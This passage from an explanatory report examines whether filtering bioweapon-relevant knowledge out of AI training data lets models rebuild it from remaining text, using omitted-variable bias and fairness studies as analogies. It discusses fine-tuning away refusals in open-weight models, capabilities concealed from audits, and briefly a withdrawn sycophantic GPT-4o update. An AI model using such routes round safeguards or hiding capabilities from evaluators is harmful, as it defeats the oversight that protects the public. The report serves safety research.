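# Does filtering hazardous content out of training data push it into proxies?

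## What do filtering, later removal and "proxy" mean here?

In pretraining data filtering, the developer of an AI model removes hazardous material from the training data before training. The best-known target is knowledge that could help someone build a biological or chemical weapon. The main alternative is to train the model on unfiltered data and remove the dangerous knowledge afterwards.

One worry about filtering comes from statistics. When an analyst leaves a relevant variable out of a model, correlated variables can absorb its effect (omitted-variable bias). Lenders and employers forbidden to use a trait such as race have sometimes relied on something correlated with it. If language models behave similarly, a developer who deletes the virology papers may get a model that reaches the same answers using the remaining biology text, and testers may not notice.

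A language model is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, an algorithm adjusts the weights so that the model learns to predict text from a corpus that now contains trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words). Some biology models learn in much the same way from protein or DNA sequences. Fine-tuning is further training on a far smaller set of examples. Developers use it to make a model follow instructions or refuse certain requests, and anyone else who has the weights can use it for their own purposes.

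That last possibility matters most for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. A company that runs a model on its own computers can screen requests, watch for misuse and withdraw a bad version. OpenAI, for example, withdrew an excessively sycophantic update to GPT-4o in April 2025. None of this works on a downloaded copy. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that users can easily switch off any external filter and fine-tune refusals away, and that nobody can recall copies already downloaded. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b had over 3 million downloads a month when they wrote. They also concede that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any safeguard, so the practical aim is to make safeguards harder to undo.

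This is why filtering is appealing. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) states that "a capability that was never learned cannot be reactivated by a downstream user". This is true, but filtering helps only if a model that never sees the documents also never learns the capability, and whether that happens is in dispute.

### Filter first, or train and then excise

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) give the fullest public account of a filter for hazardous knowledge. They had a language model extract roughly 6,000 key terms from 24,453 documents on biology relevant to weapons. A simple program then searched every pretraining document for those terms, and about 92% of the documents passed. The rest went to a classifier, a small language model fine-tuned on some 198,000 labelled documents, which estimated the probability that a document belonged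 to the unwanted subject. Documents that scored above a chosen threshold were removed. String searches take almost no computation, and because the classifier read only the documents they caught, it added less than 1% to the computation that training required. After filtering, the developer pretrains a model from scratch on the remaining documents.

In practice, the team filtered the main corpus with the keyword list alone and removed every document it flagged, 8.42% of the total, accepting the loss of many harmless ones. They used the classifier only in the weaker of their two filters, and only for a short final stage of training on higher-quality text.

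In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) scored every document with a classifier and removed those above a threshold. They first compared six ways of building the classifier on artificial test documents. The best was a large model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with written instructions on what counts as harmful. Its F1 score, which combines the share of harmful documents caught with the share of flagged documents that are actually harmful, was 0.96 out of a possible 1. Running it over a whole corpus would have cost too much, so they used a small fine-tuned model that scored 0.94. When they tried the large model as a second check on the small one's decisions, the resulting filter slightly *raised* the trained model's score on hazardous questions. They suspect that real web pages differ too much from the artificial test documents.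 A filter can therefore score well in testing and still work poorly on real data, which may be why some filtered models still know hazardous things.

Filters can also remove single tokens and keep the rest of the document, as Rathi and Radford do in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026).

The other strategy is excision. The model learns the hazardous material, and the developer then removes what it learned from the weights or from the activations, the internal signals that the weights produce as the model reads. One form is unlearning, which is further training after pretraining meant to suppress chosen knowledge. The developer collects examples of what the model should lose and examples of what it should keep, then adjusts the weights until the model fails on the first set but still works on the second.

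Localisation starts earlier, during training. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes a version in which the developer adds spare neurons to the network for each hazardous subject. Only the virology neurons learn from a virology text, for example. After training, the developer can delete those neurons or keep them for a vetted laboratory. Anthropic calls filtering "a blunt instrument" by comparison, because each filtered training run produces one model with one fixed set of abilities. Anthropic has not used its localisation method in any production Claude model.

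Researchers judge filtering and excision by the same criteria. The forget domain is the subject the model should not know, and the retain domain is everything it should still know. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, for example, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) take all viral proteins as the forget domain and all other proteins as the retain domain. They count a filtered model as recovered once further training brings it level with an unfiltered model on the same measure. The amount of training this takes is the recovery cost.

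"Removed" can mean two things. Let *D* be the whole corpus, *S* the documents that somebody has identified for removal, and *S*<sub>full</sub> every document in the corpus that contains the unwanted subject. Let *A*(*D* ∖ *S*) be the model that results from training on everything except *S*, and *A*(*D* ∖ *S*<sub>full</sub>) the model that results from training on everything except *S*<sub>full</sub>. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers have confused the goal of matching the first model with the goal of matching the second. In the paper's example, a shape classifier trained without two particular circles still recognises them, because plenty of other circles remain in its training data.

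Filtering produces *A*(*D* ∖ *S*) by construction. How close this comes to *A*(*D* ∖ *S*<sub>full</sub>) depends on how much the filter caught. Even with a perfect filter, documents with no hazardous content of their own might jointly supply the capability. Triantafillou and colleagues accept that very general abilities may have no natural *S*<sub>full</sub>, because such abilities draw on too many kinds of example.

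### Two meanings of "proxy"

In the literature on discrimination, a proxy is a permitted input that substitutes for a forbidden one in making a prediction, as a postcode may for race. For a language model, the substitute could be a permitted document or an internal feature of the network. Filtering might push knowledge "into proxies" in this sense.

The main papers on filtering use "proxy" in a different sense. Their standard test is WMDP, short for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a set of multiple-choice questions written by subject experts. The biology part, WMDP-Bio, has about 1,200 questions on topics that are close to weapons work but harmless in themselves, such as which viral vectors can carry genes into both dividing and non-dividing cells. *Deep Ignorance*, a plain-language account by EleutherAI, the research group that led the project, says this harmlessness let the team be fairly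 open about its data and results. Goldman (2025), in *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons?*, describes the proxy material as "safe stand-ins for dangerous content".

When O'Brien and colleagues report that their filter keeps a model from acquiring "biothreat proxy knowledge", they mean that the model does badly on the harmless questions. A reader thinking of the postcode case could easily misread this as a claim that the filter also removed the substitutes, which would settle the whole matter. It is safer to keep "proxy" for the substitute and to call a test like WMDP a stand-in benchmark.

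Stand-in benchmarks also have weaknesses. On WMDP-Bio, always picking the longest answer scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. O'Brien and colleagues therefore discarded every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868, and built a second version that scores each answer separately so that the model cannot compare them. Without these changes, part of a filtered model's score may reflect test-taking skill, which filtering biology papers does not affect. Even with them, the benchmark measures recall of facts, such as those about viral vectors, which is far short of the ability to plan and troubleshoot laboratory work.

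### Three claims to test

The worry about proxies bundles together three claims, and evidence for one of them need not support the others.

Substitution is the claim that a filtered model regains the removed capability from the material that remains. Casper and colleagues list a version of it as an open problem, asking whether unsafe capabilities can emerge from benign data that a filter has approved. The claim would gain support if a thoroughly filtered model performed about as well on the forget domain as an otherwise identical unfiltered model. The support would be stronger if the gap closed as models grew, since larger models should be better at piecing together facts that no single document states. The most direct evidence would be a filtered model that relies *more heavily* on some permitted material than the unfiltered model does, because that is what happens when a model uses postcode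 in place of race. Scores near chance would count against substitution, as would a gap that widens with model size, or a capability that returns only when someone trains the model on the deleted documents.

Two things can be mistaken for substitution. Hazardous documents may have slipped through the filter, so the model learned the subject directly from them. Or a user may paste a hazardous paper into the prompt, and the model may read it competently. The second case is a serious safety concern, but the model has not rebuilt anything from its training data.

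Concealment is the claim that filtering leaves a capability in place but makes an audit less likely to find it. An audit here is any test of a model's knowledge or abilities, whether by questions, further training or reading its internal activations. If a filtered model fails the questions but passes them after fine-tuning on unrelated text, and the fine-tuning was far too brief to teach it the subject, that is good evidence of concealment. Other good evidence would be finding the knowledge in the model's activations, or seeing the model succeed at practical tasks after failing the questions. The case for concealment is weaker if the model still fails after hostile prompting and unrelated fine-tuning, and then learns the subject no faster than a model that was never exposed to it. A low score alone doesn't distinguish concealment from a lack of knowledge. Substitution doesn't imply concealment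 either, because a model that had rebuilt its virology from general biology might show that knowledge as soon as it is questioned.

The last claim is that excision works better than filtering. The reasoning is that a model trained on the hazardous material has less need to build substitutes for it, so cutting out what it learned should leave less behind. A fair test compares models with the same size, starting corpus and performance on the retain domain. The claim holds if the excised models score lower on the forget domain and need more fine-tuning to regain the knowledge. It fails if a little fine-tuning brings the knowledge back, since excision must then have suppressed it without deleting it. Unlearning and localisation work so differently that a result for one is weak evidence about the other.

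### Who filters now, and how much they disclose

OpenAI has filtered hazardous knowledge out of training data since at least GPT-4o. Its *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) mentions using safety classifiers to screen out several kinds of harmful data, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear material. OpenAI reused those filters for its open-weight models, with particular attention to "hazardous biosecurity knowledge", according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). A companion paper, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), reports that OpenAI cut several biology datasets roughly in half, which is one of the few figures any large developer has given. In 2026, OpenAI described the filtering for GPT-5.6 only in general terms, as "rigorous filtering to maintain data quality and mitigate potential risks".

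Anthropic has published experiments in more detail than most developers, but they concern research models. It describes the pretraining data for a current product, Claude Sonnet 5.5, as "large, diverse datasets". Some developers filter out other kinds of content. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes removing personal data and sexual content, and leaves detection tailored to individual harms for future training.

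O'Brien and colleagues found that, as of mid-2025, no large developer had disclosed precise details of what it filtered, how, how much, or how it checked the result. Casper and colleagues make the same complaint about model cards. In a wider survey about toxic and biased text rather than weapons, *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2026), Stranisci and Hardmeier reviewed 55 technical reports and found no mention of a filtering strategy for ten models, including GPT-4, DeepSeek-V3 and an early Claude. They conclude that developers now tend not to release their filtering scripts or results. EleutherAI attributes developers' silence about filtering to competition and fear of copyright suits.

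Muse Spark, which Meta released in April 2026, shows why this lack of disclosure matters. Meta wrote that its protections begin with "filtering the data the model learns from". Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* gives the model 88.4% on WMDP-Bio, level with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at 88.7%, and rates it as probably "high risk" for chemical and biological misuse before safeguards. The report's section on chemical and biological mitigations covers refusals and monitoring, and Meta notes there that it does not list every measure. The filter may have been narrow and never aimed at this kind of knowledge, or it may have been broad and the model regained the knowledge another way. Only the second would be substitution, and nobody outside Meta can tell which happened.

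Biology models are the exception. According to Maiwald and colleagues, the developers of Evo 2, which learns from DNA, left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (the group that includes animals, plants and fungi), and the developers of the protein model ESM3-open left out a large set of viral proteins. This data is easier to filter precisely because public databases already label sequences by organism. With these labels, Maiwald and colleagues could define six nested sets for removal, from every viral protein and its close relatives down to influenza A alone, and count the sequences in each. Ordinary text has no such labels, and whether a passage is harmful depends on context, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes.

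## Why can leaving out a variable push its effect onto others?

The effect is easiest to see in a linear model with two inputs. Suppose that an outcome *Y* depends on *X* and *Z* like this:

*Y* = *aX* + *bZ* + *e*

Here *a* and *b* are fixed numbers and *e* is random noise unrelated to either input. *Using sensitive personal data may be necessary for avoiding discrimination* (Žliobaitė and Custers, 2016) uses an example in which *Y* is salary, *X* is education and *Z* is ethnicity. An analyst with data on all three can estimate *a* and *b* by linear regression, which chooses the coefficients that minimize the sum of the squared prediction errors.

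Now suppose the analyst may not use *Z* and fits a straight line to *X* alone. The slope of that line is Cov(*X*, *Y*) / Var(*X*), where the covariance Cov measures how far two quantities rise and fall together, and the variance Var measures how spread out one quantity is. Substituting the true formula for *Y* gives:

slope = Cov(*X*, *aX* + *bZ* + *e*) / Var(*X*) = *a* + *b* · Cov(*X*, *Z*) / Var(*X*)

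The noise drops out because it has no covariance with *X*. This leaves the true effect *a* plus an extra term, the omitted-variable bias. The ratio in that term is the slope from predicting *Z* from *X*. So the coefficient on *X* also includes the effect of *Z*, multiplied by how much *Z* tends to rise with each unit of *X*.

This happens only if *Z* affects *Y* (*b* is not zero) and *Z* correlates with *X* (the covariance is not zero). If ethnicity made no difference to salary among equally educated people, dropping it would do no harm. *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025) states the same exception for insurance prices calculated by any kind of model. Dropping ethnicity would also leave the slope unchanged if it had no correlation with education. When both conditions hold, collecting more data doesn't remove the bias, because the bias comes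 from the relation between the variables.

The extra term can be negative. *Eliminating Latent Discrimination* (Ghili, Kazemi and Karbasi, 2018) gives an invented record of eight college applicants from two groups. Applicants from the first group have higher test scores, but the college rejects one of them while admitting an otherwise identical applicant from the second. Belonging to the first group therefore lowers the chance of admission and is correlated with high scores. A model trained without group membership can fit this record better by giving test scores too little weight and extracurricular activities too much.

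When a model has several permitted inputs, the missing variable's effect shifts to those that correlate with it. In *Marrying Fairness and Explainability in Supervised Learning*, Grabowicz, Perello and Mishra (2022) imagine a lender who sets interest rates based on salary and, illegally, on race. Salary has no correlation with race, while postcode, which the lender ignores, has a correlation of *r*. If a developer trains a model on the lender's decisions and leaves race out, the coefficient on salary does not change, but postcode acquires a coefficient proportional to *r*. The model therefore charges people more for living in certain areas.

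### A worked example

Let *Y* = *X* + 2*Z*, so that *a* is 1 and *b* is 2. *Z* is 0 for half the population and 1 for the other half. *X* averages 0 in the first group and 2 in the second, and has a variance of 1 within each group.

Across the whole population *X* averages 1 and *Z* averages 0.5. The product *XZ* is zero for everyone in the first group and averages 2 in the second, so it averages 1 overall. The covariance is therefore 1 − (1 × 0.5) = 0.5. The variance of *X* is 2, of which 1 comes from the spread within the groups and 1 from the distance between them. Without *Z*, the slope on *X* is:

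1 + 2 × 0.5 / 2 = 1.5

The regression line is now *Y* = 0.5 + 1.5*X*. One unit of *X* still adds only 1 to anyone's outcome. The extra 0.5 in the slope arises because people with a high *X* are more likely to have *Z* = 1.

This line predicts *Y* from *X* alone better than any other straight line. It is "biased" only if the analyst wants the slope to show what *X* does by itself, or wants the predictions to carry no information about *Z*. Training a model purely to predict *Y* does not keep the slope at 1, because a slope of 1.5 gives a lower error. With the best available constant, the average squared error is 1 at a slope of 1 and 0.5 at a slope of 1.5. The steeper slope therefore removes half of the error that leaving out *Z* would otherwise cause.

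The change in the slope is a poor guide to how much the model recovers, though. If the second group's average *X* moves from 2 to 10, the groups barely overlap and *X* predicts *Z* almost perfectly. The average squared error without *Z* falls to about 0.04, so the model has recovered nearly all of *Z*'s effect. But the slope rises only from 1 to about 1.19, because *X* varies so widely that a small increase in its coefficient is enough to account for that effect.

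### More flexible models

Economists call the model without *Z* the "short" regression and the model with it the "long" one. The formula above holds only for linear models. For nonlinear models, *Long Story Short* (2021) likewise defines the bias as the difference between the short and long answers, and derives a general expression for it.

For predictions, the relation is simple enough to write down. Let *m*(*x*, *z*) be the average outcome among people with *X* = *x* and *Z* = *z*. Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022), in *A multi-task network approach for calculating discrimination-free insurance prices*, show that the best prediction from *X* alone is:

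Σ<sub>*z*</sub> *m*(*x*, *z*) · P(*Z* = *z* | *X* = *x*)

That is, the best model without *Z* gives the same predictions as a procedure that first works out from *X* how likely each value of *Z* is, then averages the full model's predictions using those probabilities. Nobody has to program the first step, because it follows from predicting well, whether the model is a straight line or a neural network. A more flexible model comes closer to the formula. In the worked example, if *X* follows a bell curve within each group, a person with *X* = 3 has a 98% chance of belonging to the second group. The best curve predicts 4.96 for that person, close to the true value of 5 for the second group and far from the 3 that would be right for the first. The curve's average squared error is about 0.45, compared with 0.5 for the straight line.

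When *X* is text, it can be used to guess *Z* very accurately. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, studied 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy. They turned the essays, CVs, transcripts and reference letters into embeddings (lists of numbers that a language model computes from a text) and trained a simple model to predict each applicant's gender from them. Given one man and one woman at random, the model could tell which was which 99.6% of the time. When they rewrote the applications to hide names, pronouns and other signs of gender, this figure fell only to 81.3%, compared with 50% for random guessing. The remaining clues were statistical patterns spread thinly through the text, so no list of forbidden words would have caught them.

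### Training with the variable, then neutralising it

One remedy is to include *Z* during training so that the model can estimate the effects of *X* and *Z* separately. The developer can then neutralise *Z* when the model makes predictions. Žliobaitė and Custers conclude that a developer needs to collect data on race to build a model that doesn't discriminate by race, which is an uncomfortable result for privacy law.

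Pope and Sydnor (2011) proposed a version of this for economics in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, and Lindholm and colleagues name it as a forerunner of their own. The developer trains a model on *X* and *Z* together, then computes each person's prediction at every possible value of *Z* and averages the results, using the same weights for everybody. The weights are usually each group's share of the population. In the formula above, this replaces P(*Z* = *z* | *X* = *x*), which depends on the person's *X*, with P(*Z* = *z*), which does not, so the prediction no longer uses *X* as a proxy for *Z*.

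In the worked example, half the population has *Z* = 1, so the averaged prediction is *X* + 1 and the slope on *X* returns to its true value. The table compares the methods.

| Method | Prediction at *X* = −1 | At *X* = 1 | At *X* = 3 | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train and predict with *Z* | −1 or 1 | 1 or 3 | 3 or 5 | 0 |
| Train without *Z*, straight line | −1 | 2 | 5 | 0.50 |
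| Train without *Z*, best curve | −0.96 | 2 | 4.96 | 0.45 |
| Train with *Z*, then average over it | 0 | 2 | 4 | 1.00 |

Averaging doubles the error of the straight line that omits *Z*. Any method that keeps the slope at 1 to prevent *X* from standing in for *Z* will have at least this much error. A regulator worried about proxies might forbid *X* as well, which is the harsher alternative that Pope and Sydnor want to improve on. In this example, the model could then predict only the overall average, with an error of 5.

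Ghili and colleagues take a slightly different route, which they call train-then-mask. It has three steps:

1. Train the most accurate classifier possible on all the features, including the sensitive one.
2. When making predictions, set the sensitive feature to the same value for everyone, for example *Z* = 0.
3. Add a constant to every score, chosen to make the final decisions as accurate as possible on data held back from training.

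The order of steps resembles excision, where a language model learns hazardous material before the developer removes it. But here the developer knows exactly which input to mask, and that input is a single column in a table.

Ghili and colleagues describe what train-then-mask achieves in terms of two kinds of discrimination. A classifier *h* has no explicit discrimination if it gives the same score to any two people whose permitted features match, even if they belong to different groups. It has no latent discrimination if it preserves the ranking within each group given by *h\**, the most accurate unrestricted classifier. This means that *h* must tie any two members of a group whom *h\** ties, and it may tie but not reverse any two whom *h\** scores differently.

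The second definition compares people within the same group, even though proxies usually cause harm between groups. Because *h\** can use *Z* directly, it doesn't have to use other features as proxies for it. When it compares two people from the same group, *Z* is equal for both, so the comparison depends on their other merits. A classifier that uses postcode in place of race will distort these comparisons. In the lending example, the full model gives two applicants of the same race and salary the same rate, but the model trained without race charges them different rates if they live in different areas.

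This test can miss cases. In the worked example, raising the slope on *X* from 1 to 1.5 doesn't change anyone's rank within either group, so the model passes even though the slope now includes part of *Z*'s effect. With only one permitted feature, a linear model fails the test only if the slope changes sign. If *Y* were *X* − 6*Z*, the slope without *Z* would be −0.5, which would reverse the ranking within both groups. With several permitted features, a change in their relative weights can also make the model fail.

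#### The theorem and its condition

Ghili and colleagues prove that train-then-mask satisfies both definitions, and that with the right constant it is the most accurate classifier that does. The proof requires *h\** to be separable in *Z*, meaning that it has the form:

*h\**(*z*, *x*) = *g*(*z*, *K*(*x*))

*K* combines all the permitted features into one number without using the group. The function *g* then combines *K* with *Z*, and a higher *K* must always move the score in the same direction. Logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no outcomes, has this form. It adds up the weighted features, adds a fixed amount for group membership, and converts the total to a probability.

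The fairness part of the proof relies on separability. After masking, the score no longer depends on *Z*, so there is no explicit discrimination. Within a group, *Z* is constant, so *h\** ranks people by *K* alone, as the masked classifier does. The two rankings therefore agree, and adding the same constant to every score doesn't change them.

Suppose instead that a feature has opposite effects in the two groups. For example, more years in the last job might raise an applicant's score in group 0 and lower it in group 1. If two applicants differ only in that one has three years and the other has five, the full model scores the one with five years higher when both are in group 0 and lower when both are in group 1. A classifier that doesn't use the group must rank them the same way in both cases, so its ranking will differ from the full model's in one of them. Masking with *Z* = 0 would apply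 group 0's ranking to everyone.

The only way to avoid this is to give the two applicants the same score. Ghili and colleagues note that a classifier that gives everybody the same score always satisfies their definitions, though it is useless. They prove that under a stricter definition, in which *h* must also preserve every strict preference, no classifier passes without separability.

Averaging over *Z* has the same problem. Suppose *Y* equals *X* in the group where *Z* = 0 and −*X* in the other, and the groups are of equal size. Averaging then predicts zero for everyone, while masking at *Z* = 0 predicts *X* for everyone. Neither prediction gives "the effect of *X* with *Z* removed", because *X* has no single effect here. Grabowicz and colleagues prefer averaging to masking because any one reference value for *Z* is arbitrary and can reduce accuracy. *Learning from Discriminatory Training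 Data* (2019) shows that averaging is the best correction when discrimination adds an amount to the outcome, which is again a case without interactions.

Neural networks are generally not separable, so the theorem doesn't cover them. Ghili and colleagues also tested train-then-mask on a small neural network with three hidden layers, using standard datasets on income, credit and reoffending. The method still reduced discrimination without much loss of accuracy. But latent discrimination was higher than with a linear classifier, and they suggest that this is because a non-separable model has more ways to use proxies.

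The missing variable can also be something other than *Z*. Isley and colleagues found that their model of admissions scores, trained on the real scores, slightly favoured women. Changing an application's gender cues from female to male lowered the predicted score by 0.64 points, give or take 0.56, on a scale from 4 to 20. The admissions officers showed no significant gender gap once Isley and colleagues accounted for 396 measures of merit that the officers considered relevant. Their explanation is that the embeddings failed to capture some of those merits, so the model used gender, which correlated with them, as a proxy. Averaging over gender removed women's advantage and so penalised those who had earned it.

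### Testing for a proxy by training twice

Omitted-variable bias can also be used to find proxies. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (Tschantz, 2022) describes an approach that several earlier authors share. An auditor trains the same algorithm with and without the forbidden variable, then measures how heavily each model relies on some permitted input. In a linear model, the size of the input's coefficient can measure this reliance. If the model relies on the input less when the forbidden variable is available, the auditor concludes that the input was a proxy for it. If reliance hardly changes, the input was useful for other reasons.

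The test gives the right answer in the worked example. The coefficient on *X* is 1.5 without *Z* and 1 with it, so a third of the slope in the model without *Z* comes from *X* acting as a proxy for *Z*. In principle, one could compare a filtered language model with an otherwise identical unfiltered one in the same way.

Tschantz objects that the test fails when inputs are redundant. Suppose that *X*<sub>1</sub> and *X*<sub>2</sub> are always equal, and that *Y* equals both. A model can predict *Y* perfectly with any pair of coefficients that add up to 1. Ridge regression, which penalises the sum of the squared coefficients, gives each input a coefficient of 0.5. If it is trained on only one input, it gives that input a coefficient of 1. An auditor testing whether *X*<sub>1</sub> is a proxy for *X*<sub>2</sub> will see its coefficient double when *X*<sub>2</sub> is removed and conclude that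 it is, but the same test would also lead them to conclude that *X*<sub>2</sub> is a proxy for *X*<sub>1</sub>. The numbers don't show which input is the real cause, and Tschantz thinks only knowledge of the subject can settle that.

Lasso regression makes the problem worse because it penalises the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, which is the same for 0.5 and 0.5 as for 1 and 0. The algorithm may therefore split the weight between two inputs in almost any way, and a trivial change in the data can move all of it from one to the other. An auditor could then find a strong proxy in one training run and none in the next.

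Comparing the accuracy of the two models partly avoids this problem. It is more reliable than comparing their coefficients because the predictions are the same however the algorithm splits the weight, and dropping *X*<sub>2</sub> does not reduce accuracy. But it shows only whether the remaining inputs can replace the missing one, not which of them did so.

Tschantz also separates two ideas that the test tends to merge. A model may use a permitted input because the forbidden one is unavailable, even if the two are uncorrelated. He imagines two unrelated inputs, either of which would make the predictions accurate enough. The permitted one is more expensive, so the model uses it only when the forbidden one is unavailable. A model may also use an input because it correlates with the forbidden one, and keep using it when the forbidden one is available. Ridge regression often does this because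 it tends to spread weight across all the inputs that improve its predictions.

The algorithm also affects which inputs act as proxies. Suppose that the forbidden variable is the product of two permitted numbers, and that a third permitted number is a noisy copy of that product. A linear model cannot multiply its inputs, so it relies on the noisy copy. A more powerful model can compute the product exactly, so it relies less on the copy. An audit of the linear model would identify the copy as a proxy but miss the combination of inputs that the more powerful model uses. Tschantz concludes that proxy discrimination has no single clear definition, and that almost any useful feature is at least a weak proxy for something.

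### When leaving a variable out helps

So far the outcome *Y* has been what the developer wanted to predict, but often it isn't. Courts want to know who will commit another crime, but their records only show who was arrested. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2023) uses this as its main example of label bias, where the recorded outcome differs systematically from the true one. The paper shows that when the labels are biased, omitting a variable can improve predictions of the true outcome.

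Suppose two people have the same number of past arrests, but only one lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. If the neighbourhood has little effect on how people behave, that person has probably committed fewer offenses, because it takes fewer to build up the same record there. He is therefore less likely to offend again, but more likely to be *arrested* again because of the heavier policing. A model trained on arrests and given the neighbourhood will rate him as the higher risk, which is correct for arrests but wrong for crime.

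In general, let *Y* be the true outcome, *Y′* the recorded one, *Z* the variable that might be left out and *X* the other inputs. Suppose the model's prediction is linear in *Z*. If, among people with the same *X*, *Z* is positively correlated with *Y′* and negatively correlated with *Y*, or the other way round, then a model trained on *Y′* without *Z* predicts *Y* at least as well as one trained with it. Nobody can check the correlation with *Y* from the records, so the developer has to assume something about how the records were produced.

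Zanger-Tishler and colleagues give a small linear model of arrests that makes the effect easy to calculate. All its variables have a variance of 1, so always predicting the average gives a squared error of 1. With their settings, and with no effect of neighbourhood on behaviour, adding neighbourhood to past arrests reduces the error in predicting future arrests from 0.95 to 0.84. It also increases the error in predicting future *behaviour* from 0.98 to 1.14, which is worse than always predicting the average.

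This example has omitted-variable bias. Neighbourhood affects arrests and correlates with past arrests, so dropping it raises the coefficient on past arrests from 0.08 to 0.22. The shift is useful here because past arrests give some information about behaviour, while neighbourhood mostly reflects policing. Whether the bias does harm depends on what the developer is trying to predict, so it can't be determined from the formula for the slope alone.

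Zanger-Tishler and colleagues also tested the idea on healthcare data. Some American health systems offer extra care to patients with complex needs, and choose them with a model that predicts future medical *costs*. White patients tend to have higher costs than equally sick Black patients because they have better access to care. The researchers trained two models to predict costs, one on 150 predictors and the other on 128, which excluded past costs and demographic details such as race. At every programme size, the smaller model selected more of the patients who went on to have at least three chronic diseases, and more Black patients. The data were a synthetic copy of real records, released in that form to protect privacy.

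The result holds only when the errors in the recorded outcome are systematic. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove that if the recorded outcome differs from the true one only by random noise that is independent of all the inputs, extra information still helps, or at least does no harm.

Label bias and omitted-variable bias can look the same from the outside. Isley and colleagues mention a hiring model at Amazon that marked down CVs containing the word "women's", as in the name of a chess club. The usual explanation is that the model copied a bias against women in Amazon's past hiring decisions. Isley and colleagues point out that a model trained on perfectly fair decisions could have done the same thing if its inputs left out some job-relevant quality that correlated with gender.

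## What happened when decision-makers were forbidden to see a trait?

When decision-makers are forbidden to use a trait, the inputs they are still allowed to use can take over its effect, but theory doesn't determine how much of it they take over in practice. In measured cases, the share ranged from almost nothing to about nine-tenths, and full substitution was not typical. In one case, human decision-makers relied on a proxy far more than the facts justified.

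### Credit scores and car insurance

American car insurers leave race, ethnicity and income out of the models they use to set premiums. Since the mid-1990s they have used credit-based insurance scores, which predict future claims from a customer's late payments, debts and credit applications. Black and Hispanic customers have much lower scores on average, so critics suspected the scores were a stand-in for race. Congress told the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency, to investigate.

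The FTC's *Credit-Based Insurance Scores* (2007) used policies from five insurers with a combined 27% of the market and matched the customers to race and ethnicity records from the Social Security Administration. The FTC first found that the scores predicted claims within each racial and ethnic group, so they could not have been only a proxy for race.

On three of the four main types of cover, race had an effect that the scores could pick up. After accounting for risk factors other than the scores, insurers paid out 48% more to Black customers than to white ones for bodily injury, 43% more for collisions and 63% more for comprehensive cover, which includes theft and fire. For Hispanic customers the figures were 25%, 33% and 45%. On the fourth type, damage to other people's property, only Asian customers had significantly higher claims. Their scores were close to the average for all drivers,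 so the scores could hardly serve as a proxy for being Asian.

The FTC fitted its models of claims with and without race, ethnicity and neighbourhood income. Without these controls, using credit scores raised the average predicted risk of Black customers by 10% and of Hispanic customers by 4.2%. With the controls, the increases were 8.9% and 3.5%. Proxying therefore accounted for about a ninth of the scores' effect on Black customers and a sixth of their effect on Hispanic customers.

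The size of the change depended on the type of cover. For bodily injury, drivers in the lowest tenth of scores had 2.20 times the risk of those in the highest tenth before the controls were added, and 2.10 times after. The ratio fell from 2.03 to 1.93 for collisions and from 1.95 to 1.74 for comprehensive cover. The FTC trusted the comprehensive result least, because it had no good measure of how theft varies by place. It found no proxy effect for property damage.

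These figures show how much of the scores' effect came from race. The FTC's loss ratios are a better guide to how much of race's effect the insurers recovered through the permitted variables. A loss ratio is the amount an insurer pays in claims for each dollar of premium. Across the four types of cover, it was 62 cents for white customers, 67 for Asian customers, 80 for Black customers and 81 for Hispanic customers. If the permitted variables had fully replaced race, premiums would have tracked each group's claims and the ratios would have been roughly equal. The comparison is loose because premiums depend on more than predicted claims, but gaps this large suggest that much of the effect of race was not reflected in premiums.

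Credit scores are a weak proxy because they are poor predictors of any one person's race. The lowest tenth of scores included 26% of Black customers, but white customers were the majority in every tenth. Other variables were also weak proxies. A measure of local accident risk raised Black customers' predicted risk by 5.4% without the controls and 4.7% with them, a proportional drop similar to that for credit scores.

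The FTC also tried to build a better score, and its basic version used 15 of 180 credit variables. When it controlled for race, ethnicity and income while choosing the variables, 13 of the 15 stayed the same, and so did the differences between groups. It then penalised variables for predicting race. This cut the share of Black customers in the lowest tenth from 27% to 14%, but the new score was much worse at predicting claims, because removing every input that correlates with a trait also removes whatever else those inputs predict.

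Pope and Sydnor applied their averaging method to profiling unemployed workers and reported that it loses less accuracy than banning the contentious variables.

One of the five FTC commissioners, Pamela Jones Harbour, dissented from the study because she distrusted "the integrity of the underlying data set", as the trade news site insideARM reported. If she was right, all of the figures above are in doubt. A lawyer quoted in a Consumer Federation of America statement (2007) accused the FTC of playing down its own findings on race. The complaint concerns the full 10% increase for Black customers, which affects what they pay whether or not it comes from proxying.

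### Three standard datasets

The experiments by Ghili and colleagues allow a more direct estimate, because they compared three versions of the same model. One used the sensitive trait, one never saw it, and one followed their train-then-mask method. They used three public datasets:

- Adult Income has 48,842 people, and the task is to predict who earns over $50,000 a year. The sensitive trait is sex.
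- German Credit has 1,000 borrowers to classify as good or bad risks, with age as the sensitive trait.
- COMPAS has 5,915 Black and white defendants, and the task is to predict who will reoffend within two years. The trait is race.

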